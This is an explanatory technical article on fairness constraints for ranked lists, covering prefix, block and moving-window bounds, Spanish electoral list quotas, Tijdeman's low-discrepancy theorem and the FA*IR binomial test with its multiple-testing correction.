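# Proportional group representation in ranked lists: prefix and block constraints, statistical tests and re-ranking algorithms

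## Ranked lists, protected groups and target shares

A ranked list orders items from best to worst, usually for a reader who will stop before the end. Search engines rank pages, and job platforms rank candidates. When the items are people, a place near the top is valuable because readers see the people listed there. Proportional group representation requires that a given group, such as women, hold a given share of the places. In a ranking, this requirement applies partway down the list as well as to the list as a whole.

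Computer scientists took up the problem in 2016 and 2017. Ke Yang and Julia Stoyanovich proposed an early measure of group fairness for rankings. Elisa Celis, Damian Straszak and Nisheeth Vishnoi published algorithms for ranking under limits on each group's representation. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) based its representation requirement on a statistical test. By 2022 the literature had grown enough to fill a 72-page survey, *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022).

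### Scores, utility and a small example

Each item in a ranking has a score, a number meant to express quality, relevance or fitness for a job. Sometimes a person writes the formula. In the survey's main example, a university adds up each applicant's school grade and two test marks. In 2017, Zehlike and colleagues devised a cruder formula for profiles on a job site. They added months of work experience to months of education and multiplied the sum by the number of profile views. In other systems, a model is trained on past data to predict the scores. Sorting only by score gives the score-order ranking, which several papers call "color-blind" because it ignores groups.

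A protected group is a group whose representation in the list someone wants to ensure, such as women or people under 25. Its target share, p, is the proportion of places it should hold. If the group's share falls below p when the list is ordered by score, one remedy is re-ranking, which reorders the finished list until it meets the target, without changing the scores or the method that produced them.

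Re-ranking lifts lower-scoring items above higher-scoring ones, so on paper it costs something, and researchers measure the cost as a loss of utility. The simplest utility is the sum of the scores on show. That sum stays the same when the items trade places, though, so a common alternative is discounted cumulative gain, or DCG, which divides each score by a number that grows with the place. If s_j is the score of the item in place j, and the list shows k places, then

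DCG = s₁/log₂(2) + s₂/log₂(3) + … + s_k/log₂(k+1)

The first score counts in full, the second at 63%, the third at half and the fourth at 43%. The normalised version, NDCG, is a list's DCG divided by that of the best possible list, so its maximum is 1.

In this example, a screen has room for four of six items. Four of the items are unprotected, with scores of 10, 9, 8 and 7, and two are protected, with scores of 6 and 5. The scores all differ, so we can refer to each item by its score.

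| Place | Item in score order | Divisor, log₂(j+1) | Contribution to DCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.000 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.585 | 5.68 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.000 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 7 | 2.322 | 3.01 |
| Total | | | 22.69 |

The score order has a DCG of about 22.69 and an NDCG of exactly 1, but it includes neither protected item. NDCG does not measure group representation. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) notes that a ranker matching candidates to jobs can have a high overall NDCG while systematically demoting one group.

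Now suppose that one of the four places must go to a protected item. Replacing the 7 in fourth place with a protected item that scores 6 lowers the DCG to 22.26, a loss of about 2%. Putting the protected item first and moving the others down gives 6, 10, 9, 8 and a DCG of 20.25, a loss of nearly 11%. Both lists have one protected item in four and a total score of 33.

Either way, a candidate who scored 7 has lost a place to one who scored 6. Here group fairness, which requires comparable outcomes across groups, conflicts with individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for people who are similar for the purpose at hand. Zehlike and colleagues count such a displacement as a loss of utility for an identifiable person. How much that loss matters depends on how much one trusts the scores. In one of their examples, a score based on flying hours undervalues pilots who had fewer chances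 to fly.

### Why the top places are worth more

The logarithm in DCG is a convention. Zehlike and colleagues note in their survey that other bases are possible and that researchers disagree about how much position should count. Position bias, the tendency to look first and longest at the top of a list, is better established.

The steepest figures come from web search, in the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), which announced a €2.42 billion fine on Google. On desktop, the ten generic results on the first page together drew about 95% of all clicks on generic results. The top result drew about 35%, and the first result on page two drew about 1%. Some of that gap could reflect better results at the top, but the Commission also had evidence that moving the first result to third place cut its clicks by about half.

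DCG also gives third place half the weight of first. But it still gives eleventh place 28% of the weight of first, while the click figures put it closer to 3%. The click figures are almost a decade old, and none come from hiring.

The slope may be gentler on other platforms. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports on a platform for short-term "spot work", where the probability that a user marked a recommendation as a favourite fell by about 10 percentage points between the first place and the sixteenth. The experimenters did not randomise the order within each list, so part of the fall may be due to which recommendations were placed higher.

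The top of a list may not be the best position when the reader is a language model. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models that screen résumés, gave four models pairs of résumés. All four picked the stronger résumé significantly more often when it came second. When it came first, two of them picked the weaker résumé more often than the stronger one.

### Why an overall share is not enough

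The best-known example comes from XING, a job platform that recruiters use mostly in German-speaking countries. In January 2017, Zehlike and colleagues looked at its search results for "economist". Women made up 27% of the first forty profiles (eleven women) but only 10% of the first ten (one woman).

The only woman in the first ten was ranked first, so a recruiter saw a woman in the first profile, followed by nine men if they continued to the tenth. The search for "copywriter" had the same two percentages, but the only woman in the first ten was seventh, so a recruiter who stopped at six saw none. For "market research analyst", men were underrepresented in the first ten, with 20% of those places compared with 43% of all forty.

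These three searches are not a fair sample of XING's results, because the researchers ran 54 queries and used three with a clear difference between the top ten and the top forty. They also did not know how XING computed its order and assumed that gender played some part. Chance could also explain the result for economists. If eleven women and 29 men were ordered at random, the first ten places would include at most one woman about 15% of the time. Whatever the cause, the share of women in each list depended on how many results were counted.

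In an example from the survey by Zehlike and colleagues, eight people apply to a university, four of them women, and the top four get interviews in ranked order. Ranked by score, the top four are man, man, woman, man. Replacing the fourth with the next-best woman gives two women in four, which matches their share of applicants, but the first two interviews still go to men. Swapping the second and third candidates then gives man, woman, man, woman.

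Bringing in the second woman lowers the sum of scores from 47 to 45 and the DCG from 31.4 to 30.5. Spacing the women out then leaves the sum unchanged and lowers the DCG only slightly, to 30.4.

Spanish lawmakers faced the same problem in elections. Parties there put up lists of candidates, and seats go to the names from the top down, so a party could meet a quota for women by putting them at the bottom of its list. A 2007 law prevented this by requiring each sex to make up at least 40% of the whole list and of every stretch of five places, as Spain's electoral board, the Junta Electoral Central, sets out in *Instrucción 8/2007, de 19 de abril* (2007). Each stretch is a fixed block, which is one of several senses of "block" in this field.

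A 2024 law went further, and most lists must now alternate women and men. In its *Instrucción 3/2025, de 6 de noviembre* (2025), the Junta Electoral Central refused to let parties use a general exception in the law to avoid the list rules. It reasoned that parties could otherwise easily defeat the law's aim by changing the order of the candidates. In municipalities of 3,000 to 5,000 residents, each sex must make up between 40% and 60% of the list, but the names can be in any order.

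### Where the target share comes from

Re-ranking algorithms take the target share p as given. Zehlike and colleagues say in their 2017 paper that the algorithm cannot determine whether a group ranks low for good reasons or bad ones, so the user has to know this and supply p.

The target share can come from the applicant pool. If 30% of the applicants are women, women should hold 30% of the places, which is how the admissions officer in the survey's example reasons. The target can also come from a wider population, such as the workforce of a region. The two shares can differ greatly when few members of the group apply. A target based on the pool leaves that shortfall in place, while a target based on the population is meant to make up for it and may require more members of the group than applied.

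*hyperFA\*IR* (2025), a reworking of the 2017 method, notes that a ranking cannot include more members of a group than the pool contains. If the forty XING economists were the whole pool, ranking all forty with a 40% target would require sixteen women, but there were only eleven.

Legislation can also set the target share. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU rules on boards' balance now in force* (2025) reported that an EU directive gave large listed companies until 30 June 2026 to reach 40% of the under-represented sex among non-executive directors, or 33% among all directors. Board seats are not ranked, however, so anyone who uses such a figure for a ranking must still decide how it should apply to different parts of the list.

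Legal targets also change. The 2017 paper cites an American goal that people with disabilities make up 12% of workers in federal agencies. A separate 7% goal for federal contractors dated from 2013, and the U.S. Department of Labor's *Modifications to the Regulations Implementing Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act* (2026) removed it in August 2026. The department argued, among other things, that the goal might in practice push contractors towards quotas, which the same regulations prohibited. One lawyer who commented on the proposal objected that the 7% applied equally to every group of jobs, although people with disabilities are not spread evenly across them, a concern relevant to any choice of p.

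Finally, an organisation can voluntarily commit itself to a share, for instance by signing a diversity charter. How far it may go depends on the country. In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, withdrew its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action in June 2026 (EEOC, 2026). Employers can no longer defend new decisions by showing that they followed those guidelines in good faith, according to the law firm Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). Supreme Court decisions that allow narrow voluntary plans in limited circumstances still stand.

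In the six-item example, the protected group is a third of the pool, so a target taken from the pool is p = 1/3. The group's share of the four places on the screen is then one and a third items, and its share of the first place alone is a third of an item. A list can't contain a fraction of an item, so even when the target is undisputed, a rule that applies at every position must also set how far below its share the group may fall at each one.

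## Prefixes, fixed blocks and moving windows

Let c(i) be the number of protected items in the first i places of a list. At a target share p, the group's proportional count in those places is p·i, and c(i) − p·i is how far the group is above or below it. Rules for group representation all limit either c(i) or the difference between two values of c. They apply to different parts of the list, and a list can satisfy one rule but violate another with the same target.

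### Five kinds of bound

Most papers replace the single target with a minimum share α and a maximum share β, which both equal p when the designer wants exactly that share. In the table, ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number and ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up.

| Where the bound applies | Condition on the protected count |
|---|---|
| One prefix, of length k | ⌊αk⌋ ≤ c(k) ≤ ⌈βk⌉ |
| Every prefix | L_i ≤ c(i) ≤ U_i for every i |
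| Prefixes whose length is a multiple of b | αh ≤ c(h) ≤ βh for h = b, 2b, 3b, … |
| Each fixed block of k places | αk ≤ c(jk) − c((j−1)k) ≤ βk for j = 1, 2, 3, … |
| Every moving window of k places | αk ≤ c(i+k) − c(i) ≤ βk for i = 0, 1, 2, … |

With several groups, each has its own count and its own bounds, and the list must satisfy all of them at once.

Bounding every prefix is the most flexible option, because the designer can choose each L_i and U_i freely. These bounds form the constraint table of Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi. A common choice is L_i = ⌊αi⌋ and U_i = ⌈βi⌉. The minimum table of FA\*IR, which comes from a statistical test, has only lower bounds.

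*Fair Rank Aggregation* (Chakraborty, Das and colleagues, 2023) defines the bound on one prefix and the bound on prefixes whose length is a multiple of b. The second bound is called block-k-fairness and exempts prefixes shorter than k. The paper also defines a "strict" version that covers every prefix of length k or more. The bound on moving windows comes from *On the Problem of Underranking in Group-Fair Ranking* (Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis, 2020).

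Papers define "block" differently. For Chakraborty and colleagues, a block is a prefix, so the bound applies to everything from the first place to the block's end. For Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis, a block is a separate stretch of the ranking, so the second block of ten covers only places 11 to 20. *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* (Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2023) also uses separate stretches but allows them to differ in size, so a block can be a results page or one screenful of a scrolling feed. The Greek letters are also swapped, with α as the minimum share for Chakraborty and colleagues and the maximum share for Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis.

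"P-fairness" is also ambiguous. *Rank Aggregation with Proportionate Fairness* (Wei, Islam and colleagues, 2022) uses it for a rule on every prefix, while Chakraborty and colleagues use it for a rule on a single prefix of given length. A claim that an algorithm produces "p-fair" or "block-fair" rankings is therefore hard to interpret without the definition used.

### Lists that separate the notions

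Take lists of twenty items, half of them protected (P) and half unprotected (N), with a target of 50%.

| List | Every prefix: at least ⌊i/2⌋ | Prefixes of 10 and 20: at least half | Each fixed block of ten: exactly half | Every window of ten: exactly half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNNNNPPPPP NNNNNPPPPP | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PPPPPPPPPP NNNNNNNNNN | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| NNNNNPPPPP PPPPPNNNNN | No | Yes | Yes | No |
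| PNPNPNPNPN PNPNPNPNPN | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first list meets the target on each page of ten and in any ten consecutive places, but a recruiter who reads only the top four profiles sees no protected candidate. The second list meets the minimum in every prefix because the protected items all come early, but its second page has none. An upper bound on each prefix would rule this list out, since the first ten items are all protected, which is well over half. In the third list both pages are balanced, yet someone who scrolls until places 6 to 15 fill the screen sees only protected items.

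Wei and colleagues give an example of the same weakness. Six women and six men apply for faculty posts, and a combined ranking puts three women first, then six men, then three women. That ranking satisfies statistical parity, an earlier criterion that compares the groups over the whole list. The woman ranks higher in 18 of the 36 possible pairs of one woman and one man. But the top three are all women, and the next six are all men. The university makes offers down the list until the posts are full, and nobody knows in advance who will decline, so Wei and colleagues want the right proportions at all twelve positions.

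Moving windows have an advantage over prefixes when candidates drop out from the top of a list. If the first three take other jobs, every stretch of k places in the remaining list was also a stretch of k places in the old one, so it still meets its bounds. Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis give this as one reason for their definition. A list that meets a minimum on prefixes can fail it after such departures, as the second list in the table does once its first ten items are removed. The advantage depends on candidates leaving from the top without gaps. If only the protected candidates leave, the others move up and a window can fail.

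### From one bound to another

Most of the links between the five notions follow from subtraction. The window from place i+1 to place i+k contains c(i+k) − c(i) protected items, against a target of p·k. If every prefix is within d items of its target, above or below, then every window is within 2d of its own target, because the errors of the two prefixes can at worst add up. The list NPPN reaches this limit when p is 50%. No prefix is more than half an item off its target, but the middle two places contain two protected items against a target of one.

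This argument needs an upper bound as well as a lower one, because a minimum on prefixes alone doesn't guarantee anything about later windows. For example, a ranking of ten P followed by ten N meets the minimum in every prefix but fails in the second block.

Fixed blocks give a weaker guarantee for prefixes. If every block of k places has exactly p·k protected items, the count is on target at the end of each block, but it can drift in between. In the worst case the k(1−p) unprotected items of a block all come first. At that point the group was due p·k(1−p) items from the block and has received none, so the shortfall is

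k·p(1−p).

Putting the protected items first in each block produces a surplus as large as the shortfall from putting them last. For blocks of ten, the error can reach 2.5 items at a 50% target and 2.1 at 30%. It returns to zero at the end of each block, so it doesn't grow with the length of the list. It matters most in the first block, which readers look at most.

Moving windows don't improve on fixed blocks at the top of the list, as the repeated pattern NNNNNPPPPP shows. They prevent clusters of one group where two blocks meet, but they allow less flexibility. When a window moves down one place, one item leaves at the top and another enters at the bottom. If the number of protected items must stay the same, both items must come from the same group. A list with exactly p·k protected items in every window of k must therefore repeat the group pattern of its first k places all the way down.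 Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis avoid this restriction by leaving room between the minimum and the maximum. Their theorem for windows requires the minimum shares to sum to less than 1 and the maximum shares to sum to more than 1.

Each fixed block of k positions is also a window, so a list that meets the bounds in every window of k also meets them in every fixed block. Adding up the blocks from the top gives the bounds on prefixes whose length is a multiple of k. Meeting these prefix bounds guarantees the block bounds only if the minimum and maximum are equal, because the count in each prefix, and therefore in each block, is then fixed. If they differ, a group can be over-represented in the first block and under-represented in the second without breaking the prefix bounds.

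Appendix B of Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues goes the other way and replaces bounds on prefixes with bounds on small blocks. Start with any ranking that meets the prefix bounds. Cut it into pairs of places (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on) and note how many items of each group every pair contains. Now require exactly those numbers, in any order within the pair. A ranking that obeys this has the same counts as the original at every even place. At an odd place it can differ by at most one item per group, so it breaks the prefix bounds by at most one. (The printed formula pairs places j and j+1, which would make the blocks overlap; the argument needs 2j−1 and 2j.)

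The result is useful because the sampling algorithm handles separate blocks more easily, but it requires first finding a ranking that meets the prefix bounds. The new rule then accepts only rankings with the same composition in each pair as that ranking. These may be a small and not very useful part of the rankings the prefix bounds allow, and the lemma does not guarantee their utility. The blocks also have to be small. With blocks of ten, the number of protected items in a prefix could be off by five, because five protected items might move from the front of a block to the back.

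### What rounding does

In the six-item example, where the target share is a third, rounding every minimum down requires one protected item by third place and doesn't require a second by fourth place. The best list is then 10, 9, 6, 8, with a DCG of 22.12, about 2.5% below the score order. For the same target, rounding up requires a protected item in first place and a second by fourth place. The best list is then 6, 10, 9, 5, with a DCG of 18.96, about 16% below the score order.

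Rounding up also makes the minimums impossible to meet when two or more groups have them. If two groups each have a minimum of 50%, both would need the first place. Most definitions therefore round minimums down and maximums up, which leaves every group a margin of less than one item in each prefix.

With separate blocks, the same rounding error can recur in every block and add up. If a group has a 40% target and each block has four places, the group is due 1.6 places per block. Rounding down requires only one, so after ten blocks the group may have only ten of the 40 places instead of 16. A prefix bound at place 40 would require all 16, since 40% of 40 is a whole number. Fixed blocks work best when p·k is a whole number.

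*An optimization-based approach to ranking aggregation with weak order outputs* (Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues, 2025) addresses an extreme form of this problem. Its rankings allow ties, and each set of tied items forms a "bucket", which may contain just one item. A 50% rule has no effect on a one-item bucket, because half of one, rounded down and up, gives a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. A ranking could therefore place one unprotected item after another, each in its own bucket, and still satisfy the rule. To prevent this, the paper applies the bounds cumulatively, to all the items in the first bucket, then the first two, and so on. If the first two buckets hold one item each, one of those two items must come from the protected group. Rounding is still necessary, because half of a three-item prefix is one and a half, and no ranking with such a prefix would qualify without it.

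Rounding can also cause errors in proofs. Chakraborty and colleagues originally claimed results for a stronger notion of fairness in the NeurIPS 2022 version of their paper, but later found that some of the technical claims were wrong because of arithmetic with floors and ceilings. Their corrected version applies the rule only at multiples of a length b for which b·α and b·β are whole numbers for every group, so nothing needs rounding.

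That repair requires long blocks for some shares. With a minimum of 25% and a maximum of 40%, the shortest b is 20. For an exact target of 27%, it is 100, and a list could then open with 73 unprotected items and still satisfy the rule. A designer who wants protection near the top has to choose rounder numbers or accept floors and ceilings.

### How close every prefix can stay to its target

For a single protected group, the rounding problem can be solved by setting c(i), the number of protected items in the first i positions, to p·i rounded to the nearest whole number. At a target of 30%, the list begins NPNNPNNNPN, where P is a protected item and N is any other. Every prefix is within half an item of its target. Every window of k items contains p·k protected items, rounded either up or down, because if two numbers differ by p·k, their rounded values differ by p·k rounded up or down.

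With three or more groups, rounding each group's count separately can produce counts that do not sum to the number of places. For example, if three groups each have a share of one third, each is due a third of the first place, and rounding to the nearest whole number gives all of them zero.

Mathematicians solved this problem in the 1970s, in another setting. Several states form a union, and each year one state provides the chairman. Every state has a weight, and at any time its number of chairmen so far should be close to its accumulated weight. With groups for states and places for years, this is proportional representation in every prefix. Liu and Reis (2025), in *Weighted Chairman Assignment and Flow-Time Scheduling*, recount how the guarantee improved. Harald Niederreiter posed the problem in 1972 and showed that with m groups the error need never exceed m − 1 items. Together with H.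 G. Meijer he reduced this to something that grows only with the logarithm of m. In 1973 Robert Tijdeman proved that one item is enough for any number of groups, and Meijer then found the exact constant:

|c(i) − target in the first i places| ≤ 1 − 1/(2m − 2), for every group and every i.

This bound is half an item for two groups, three quarters for three and five sixths for four. The theorem also covers target shares that change from place to place, and these cases rule out a smaller constant. With fixed shares, equal groups still come close to the bound. If there are m equal groups, at least one has no item in the first m − 1 places, although it is due 1 − 1/m of an item by then.

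Wei and colleagues call a ranking p-fair if each group's count differs from its exact proportional value by less than one item, so that the count is that value rounded up or down. Each group's target proportion is its share of the pool. The name and definition come from scheduling, where Sanjoy Baruah and co-authors used proportionate fairness to divide a resource among tasks over time. By Tijdeman's theorem, a p-fair ranking always exists, however many groups there are. Wei and colleagues also define a relaxed version, which allows δ more items of error in either direction. With δ = 1 and two equal groups, the top four must include at least one item from each group.

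*Discrete Low-Discrepancy Sequences* (Angel, Holroyd and colleagues, 2009) gives a short method for building the list. They learned afterwards that Tijdeman had found the same result and proof decades earlier. At each place, a group is eligible if its count so far is below its due at that place, so giving it the place leaves it less than a whole item ahead. Each eligible group has a deadline, the first place at which it would be a whole item behind if it received nothing more. The place goes to the eligible group with the earliest deadline.

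The twelve faculty applicants also differ in seniority. Three are junior, four are mid-career and five are senior, so the groups' shares are 3/12, 4/12 and 5/12. The method starts as follows.

| Place | Eligible groups, with deadlines | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Junior (4), mid-career (3), senior (3) | Senior, after a tie |
| 2 | Junior (4), mid-career (3) | Mid-career |
| 3 | Junior (4), senior (5) | Junior |
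| 4 | Mid-career (6), senior (5) | Senior |
| 5 | Junior (8), mid-career (6), senior (8) | Mid-career |

In the top three, the exact proportional shares are 0.75 junior, 1 mid-career and 1.25 senior applicants, and the list has one of each. In the top four, the shares are 1, 1.33 and 1.67, and the list has one junior, one mid-career and two senior applicants. If the method continues to the end, it will have placed every applicant from all three groups once it fills place twelve.

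No group gets too far ahead, because only eligible groups receive places. It is harder to prove that none falls too far behind, which could happen if two groups reached their deadlines at the same place. Angel and colleagues count how many items the groups must receive between the current place and any later one to avoid falling a whole item behind. At the start, this total can't exceed the number of places available, because the groups' dues sum to that number and rounding them down can't increase the total. Each choice keeps the total within the number of places left, so two groups never need the same place.

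The method assigns each place to a group but doesn't specify which member fills it. It also doesn't use the scores, so its list can be far from the original order. Finding the compliant ranking closest to that order is a separate problem.

A window's count is the difference between two prefix counts, so the error bound doubles, and with three groups every window can stay within 1.5 items of its target. Angel and colleagues asked whether one item might be enough for windows too. Liu and Reis used a computer to find a counterexample with three groups, whose shares are 1%, 48% and 51%. Over 100 places, even the best arrangement leaves some window 1.32 items away from its target. So three groups can't always be arranged so that every window contains its exact target rounded up or down, although they can always be arranged so that every prefix does.

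### When no list can comply

Tijdeman's theorem assumes that the targets sum to one and that no group runs out of members. Bounds that a designer sets by hand can be impossible to meet. For a single prefix of length k, Ando and Yokoi (2026) state in *Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints* that each group's minimum must not exceed its maximum, and its maximum must not exceed its size. The minimums must also sum to at most k, and the maximums to at least k.

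When there are several prefixes, checking each one in this way isn't enough. Suppose the first place must go to group A and the first two places must both go to group B. Either rule can be satisfied alone, but not both, because any item in the first prefix is also in the second.

Prefix and block constraints most often fail because a group runs out of members. The pool of forty XING economists includes eleven women. With a 40% target, a minimum of ⌊0.4·i⌋ women in the first i places could be met up to place 29, which requires all eleven, but place 30 requires a twelfth. Fixed blocks of ten would require four women each, so the third block would be one short. A rule for the whole list cannot set a minimum above the group's share of the pool, here 27.5%, as Aledo and colleagues point out for the last prefix in their model.

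Otherwise the rule has to stop partway through the list. Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis guarantee representation in fixed blocks only for the first part. If every group has at least n items and the highest maximum share is s, the guarantee covers ⌊n/(s·k)⌋ blocks of k places, because a group that takes s·k places in each block could run out of items after that. With at least 30 items in each group, a 60% maximum and blocks of ten, the guarantee covers five blocks.

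If a ranking includes the whole pool, limits on a group's numbers in the top k also set limits for the remaining places. One algorithm in *Fairness in Aggregation* (2026) uses this conversion. The group's minimum in the remaining places is its size minus its maximum in the top k, and its maximum there is its size minus its minimum in the top k. Raising a group above its pool share in the top k therefore lowers its share of the remaining places. For example, if 11 of 40 economists are women and the top ten must include four or five of them, the other thirty places will include six or seven, or 20% to 23%.

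### Spanish electoral lists

Spain's election rules have used several of these bounds in turn. The first, in 2007, required at least 40% of each sex in the whole list and in each fixed block of five. Chakraborty and colleagues briefly describe it as requiring 40% of candidates to be women, which omits the minimum for men and the block requirement.

Forty percent of five is two, so the blocks needed no rounding, and each had two or three candidates of each sex. But seats go to a prefix of the list, and a party could repeat the order man, man, man, woman, woman throughout. If it won three seats, all three went to men. If it won eight, two went to women (25%), and if it won thirteen, four did (31%). In each case women were 1.2 seats short of 40%, which equals the formula's k·p(1−p) for k = 5 and p = 0.4. The percentage gap shrank as the party won more seats, so the rule protected women least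 on the lists of small parties and in small constituencies.

Fixed blocks also allowed long runs of one group across a block boundary. A list could begin with two women and three men and continue with three men and two women. Both blocks met the constraint, but places 3 to 8 all went to men, so the stretch from place 4 to place 8, as long as a block, included no women.

Alternation, which the 2024 law requires of most lists, closes both gaps. Any run of consecutive places, whether or not it starts at the top of the list, has equal numbers of men and women if its length is even, and numbers that differ by one if its length is odd. This is slightly stricter than a p-fair ranking at 50%, which would also accept the order man, woman, woman, man. In the small municipalities exempt from alternation, the only bound applies to the complete list.

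## Testing every prefix with a binomial model

A rule such as "at least ⌊i/2⌋ protected items in the first i places" leaves very little room for chance. If a fair coin decided which group filled each place, 55% of lists would break the rule somewhere in their first ten places. Zehlike and colleagues (2017) set lower minimums and reject a list only if the protected group falls further behind its target than chance could plausibly explain.

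### The coin-toss model

This approach needs a model of what a fair list looks like. Yang and Stoyanovich (2016) had published one the year before in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, as a way of producing rankings with a known degree of unfairness. Their generator splits any ranking into a protected and an unprotected queue, each in its original order. It then fills each place independently, taking the next protected item with a fixed probability f and the next unprotected item otherwise. Once one queue is empty, the rest of the other follows. With f = 0, all the unprotected items come first, and with f = 1, all the protected items do.

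Zehlike and colleagues set f equal to the target share p and treat any list that this process could plausibly produce as fair. As long as neither queue runs out, the number of protected items in the first i places follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in i tosses of a biased coin. The chance of getting x protected items or fewer is

F(x; i, p) = Σ (i choose j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁱ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, x.

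A prefix with x protected items fails if F(x; i, p) is at most the significance level α. A list passes only if all its prefixes pass. Zehlike and colleagues use α = 0.1 in their experiments.

### The minimum table

With a target of 50%, the chance of no protected item in the first three places is 0.5³ = 0.125. This is above 0.1, so a list that starts with three unprotected items passes at that point. The chance of none in the first four places is 0.0625, so a list that starts with four unprotected items fails. The minimum number of protected items is therefore zero through place three and rises to one at place four.

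One protected item is enough up to place six, where the chance of one or none is (1 + 6)/64, or 0.109. At place seven that chance falls to (1 + 7)/128, or 0.0625, so the minimum rises to two. Two items are still enough at place eight, where the chance of two or fewer is 37/256, or 0.145. At place nine it falls to 46/512, or 0.090, and the minimum rises to three. The minimum rises to four at place twelve.

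Doing this for every prefix length gives the minimum table. Testing a list then only takes counting, because the table depends on p, α and the length of the list but not on who is in it. At α = 0.1, the minimum rises by one at these places:

| Target share | Places among the first twelve where the minimum rises |
|---|---|
| 10% | None |
| 20% | 11 |
| 30% | 7, 12 |
| 40% | 5, 9, 12 |
| 50% | 4, 7, 9, 12 |
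| 60% | 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 |

The test doesn't protect a small group near the top of the list. At a 10% target, it first requires a protected item at place 22, since the probability of having none is 0.9²¹ = 0.109 for the first 21 places and 0.9²² = 0.098 for the first 22.

Zehlike and colleagues applied the table to their three XING searches. At a 40% target, the "copywriter" results fail because the table requires a woman by place five and the only woman in the first ten is seventh. The "economist" results fail at place nine, where the table requires two women and the list has only one. For "market research analyst" the protected group is men, and the two in the first ten are enough for a 40% target but not for 50%.

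*FAIRSEARCH* (Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues, 2020) presents open-source software that builds these tables and applies them inside Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine. The economist list is an example in this paper too, and it passes at 30% and fails at 50%. All these results come from a table with no correction for repeated testing.

### Why repeated testing needs a correction

Each prefix taken alone wrongly fails a fair list at most 10% of the time. A list of twelve places has twelve prefixes, though, and one failure is enough to reject it. The chance that a fair list fails somewhere is the family-wise error rate, and at a 50% target it builds up like this:

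| Requirement | Fair lists that fail here for the first time | Chance | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in the first 4 | None in places 1–4 | 1/16 = 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 2 in the first 7 | One in places 1–4, none in 5–7 | 4/16 × 1/8 = 3.1% | 9.4% |
| 3 in the first 9 | Two in places 1–7, none in 8–9 | 18/128 × 1/4 = 3.5% | 12.9% |

The 18 in the last row comes from counting patterns. Seven coin tosses have 128 equally likely outcomes, and 21 of them give exactly two protected items. In three of those 21, both protected items are in places five to seven, so the list had already failed at place four, which leaves 18.

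The requirement at place twelve raises the total to 14.6%. At this target, a list of up to eight places needs no correction because its total is still below 10%. The total keeps rising for longer lists, which Zehlike and colleagues confirmed with simulated rankings.

### The AdjustSignificance algorithm

The remedy is to test each prefix at a stricter level, α_c, chosen so that the whole series of tests rejects a fair list with probability α. Because no simple formula gives α_c, Zehlike and colleagues wrote an algorithm, AdjustSignificance, that computes the family-wise error rate for a trial value of α_c.

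1. Build the minimum table for the trial level.
2. Find the places where the minimum rises, and measure the gaps between them. The paper calls each gap a "block", which adds another meaning to an overloaded word. In the example above, the blocks have 4, 3, 2 and 3 places.
3. Set up a vector S. Its entry S[i] is the probability that a fair list has i protected items so far and has not yet failed. At the start, S[0] is 1.
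4. Go through the blocks in order. For each one, update S with the binomial chances of gaining 0, 1, 2 or more protected items in that block.
5. At the end of block j, set S[j−1] to zero, which removes the lists that are one item short.
6. After the last block, add up S. The sum is the chance that a fair list passes, and one minus the sum is the error rate.

After the first block of the example, S is (1, 4, 6, 4, 1)/16. Step 5 deletes the first entry, 1/16, which is the probability of having no protected item in the first four places. Adding a block of three places makes the entry for one protected item 4/16 × 1/8, and step 5 deletes that too. These are the first two rows of the table above.

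It is enough to check a list at the ends of blocks, where the minimum rises. Between rises, the minimum stays the same and the list's count of protected items never decreases, so a list that meets the minimum at one rise can't fail before the next. This also makes the calculation quick, because it has to track only how many protected items a list contains, not where they are, so the work grows with the square of k.

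A binary search then finds the right level. If the trial α_c rejects too many fair lists, the next trial is lower, and if it rejects too few, the next is higher. For α = 0.1, Zehlike and colleagues report these corrected levels:

| Target share | k = 40 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | k = 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None found | None found | 0.0140 | 0.0122 |
| 30% | None found | 0.0220 | 0.0103 | 0.0092 |
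| 50% | 0.0313 | 0.0207 | 0.0096 | 0.0084 |
| 70% | 0.0293 | 0.0216 | 0.0094 | 0.0084 |

They checked the algorithm on batches of 10,000 simulated rankings, and the observed rejection rates closely matched its output.

In practice, it is easy to leave a block out of the calculation. The documentation of the authors' Python library on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, has an example with twenty places and a 25% target. Its uncorrected table requires a protected item by place 9, a second by place 15 and a third by place 20. The example gives the chance of rejecting a fair list as 0.115, but this covers only failures at place 9 or 15. Including the requirement at place 20 raises the chance to 0.147.

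### Why not a standard correction

Šidák's correction for k independent tests sets α_c to 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k). For 100 prefixes and α = 0.1, it gives 0.00105, about a twentieth of the 0.0207 that AdjustSignificance computes for a 50% target.

Šidák's formula is wrong here because the tests overlap. The first fifty places and the first fifty-one share fifty places, so a list that passes comfortably at one will almost certainly pass at the other. A fair list is therefore much less likely to fail at least one of a hundred such tests than at least one of a hundred independent tests. With Šidák's level, the test would reject fair lists much less than 10% of the time, but it would also let more unfair lists through. It would require only 35 protected items in the first hundred places, while the proper correction requires 40.

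### What the correction does to the top places

Even the proper correction makes every individual test more lenient, and the longer the list, the more lenient they become. Applying the published levels at a 50% target gives these minimums:

| Prefix | No correction (0.1) | Corrected for k = 100 (0.0207) | Corrected for k = 1,000 (0.0096) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 places | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First 10 places | 3 | 2 | 1 |
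| First 100 places | 44 | 40 | 38 |

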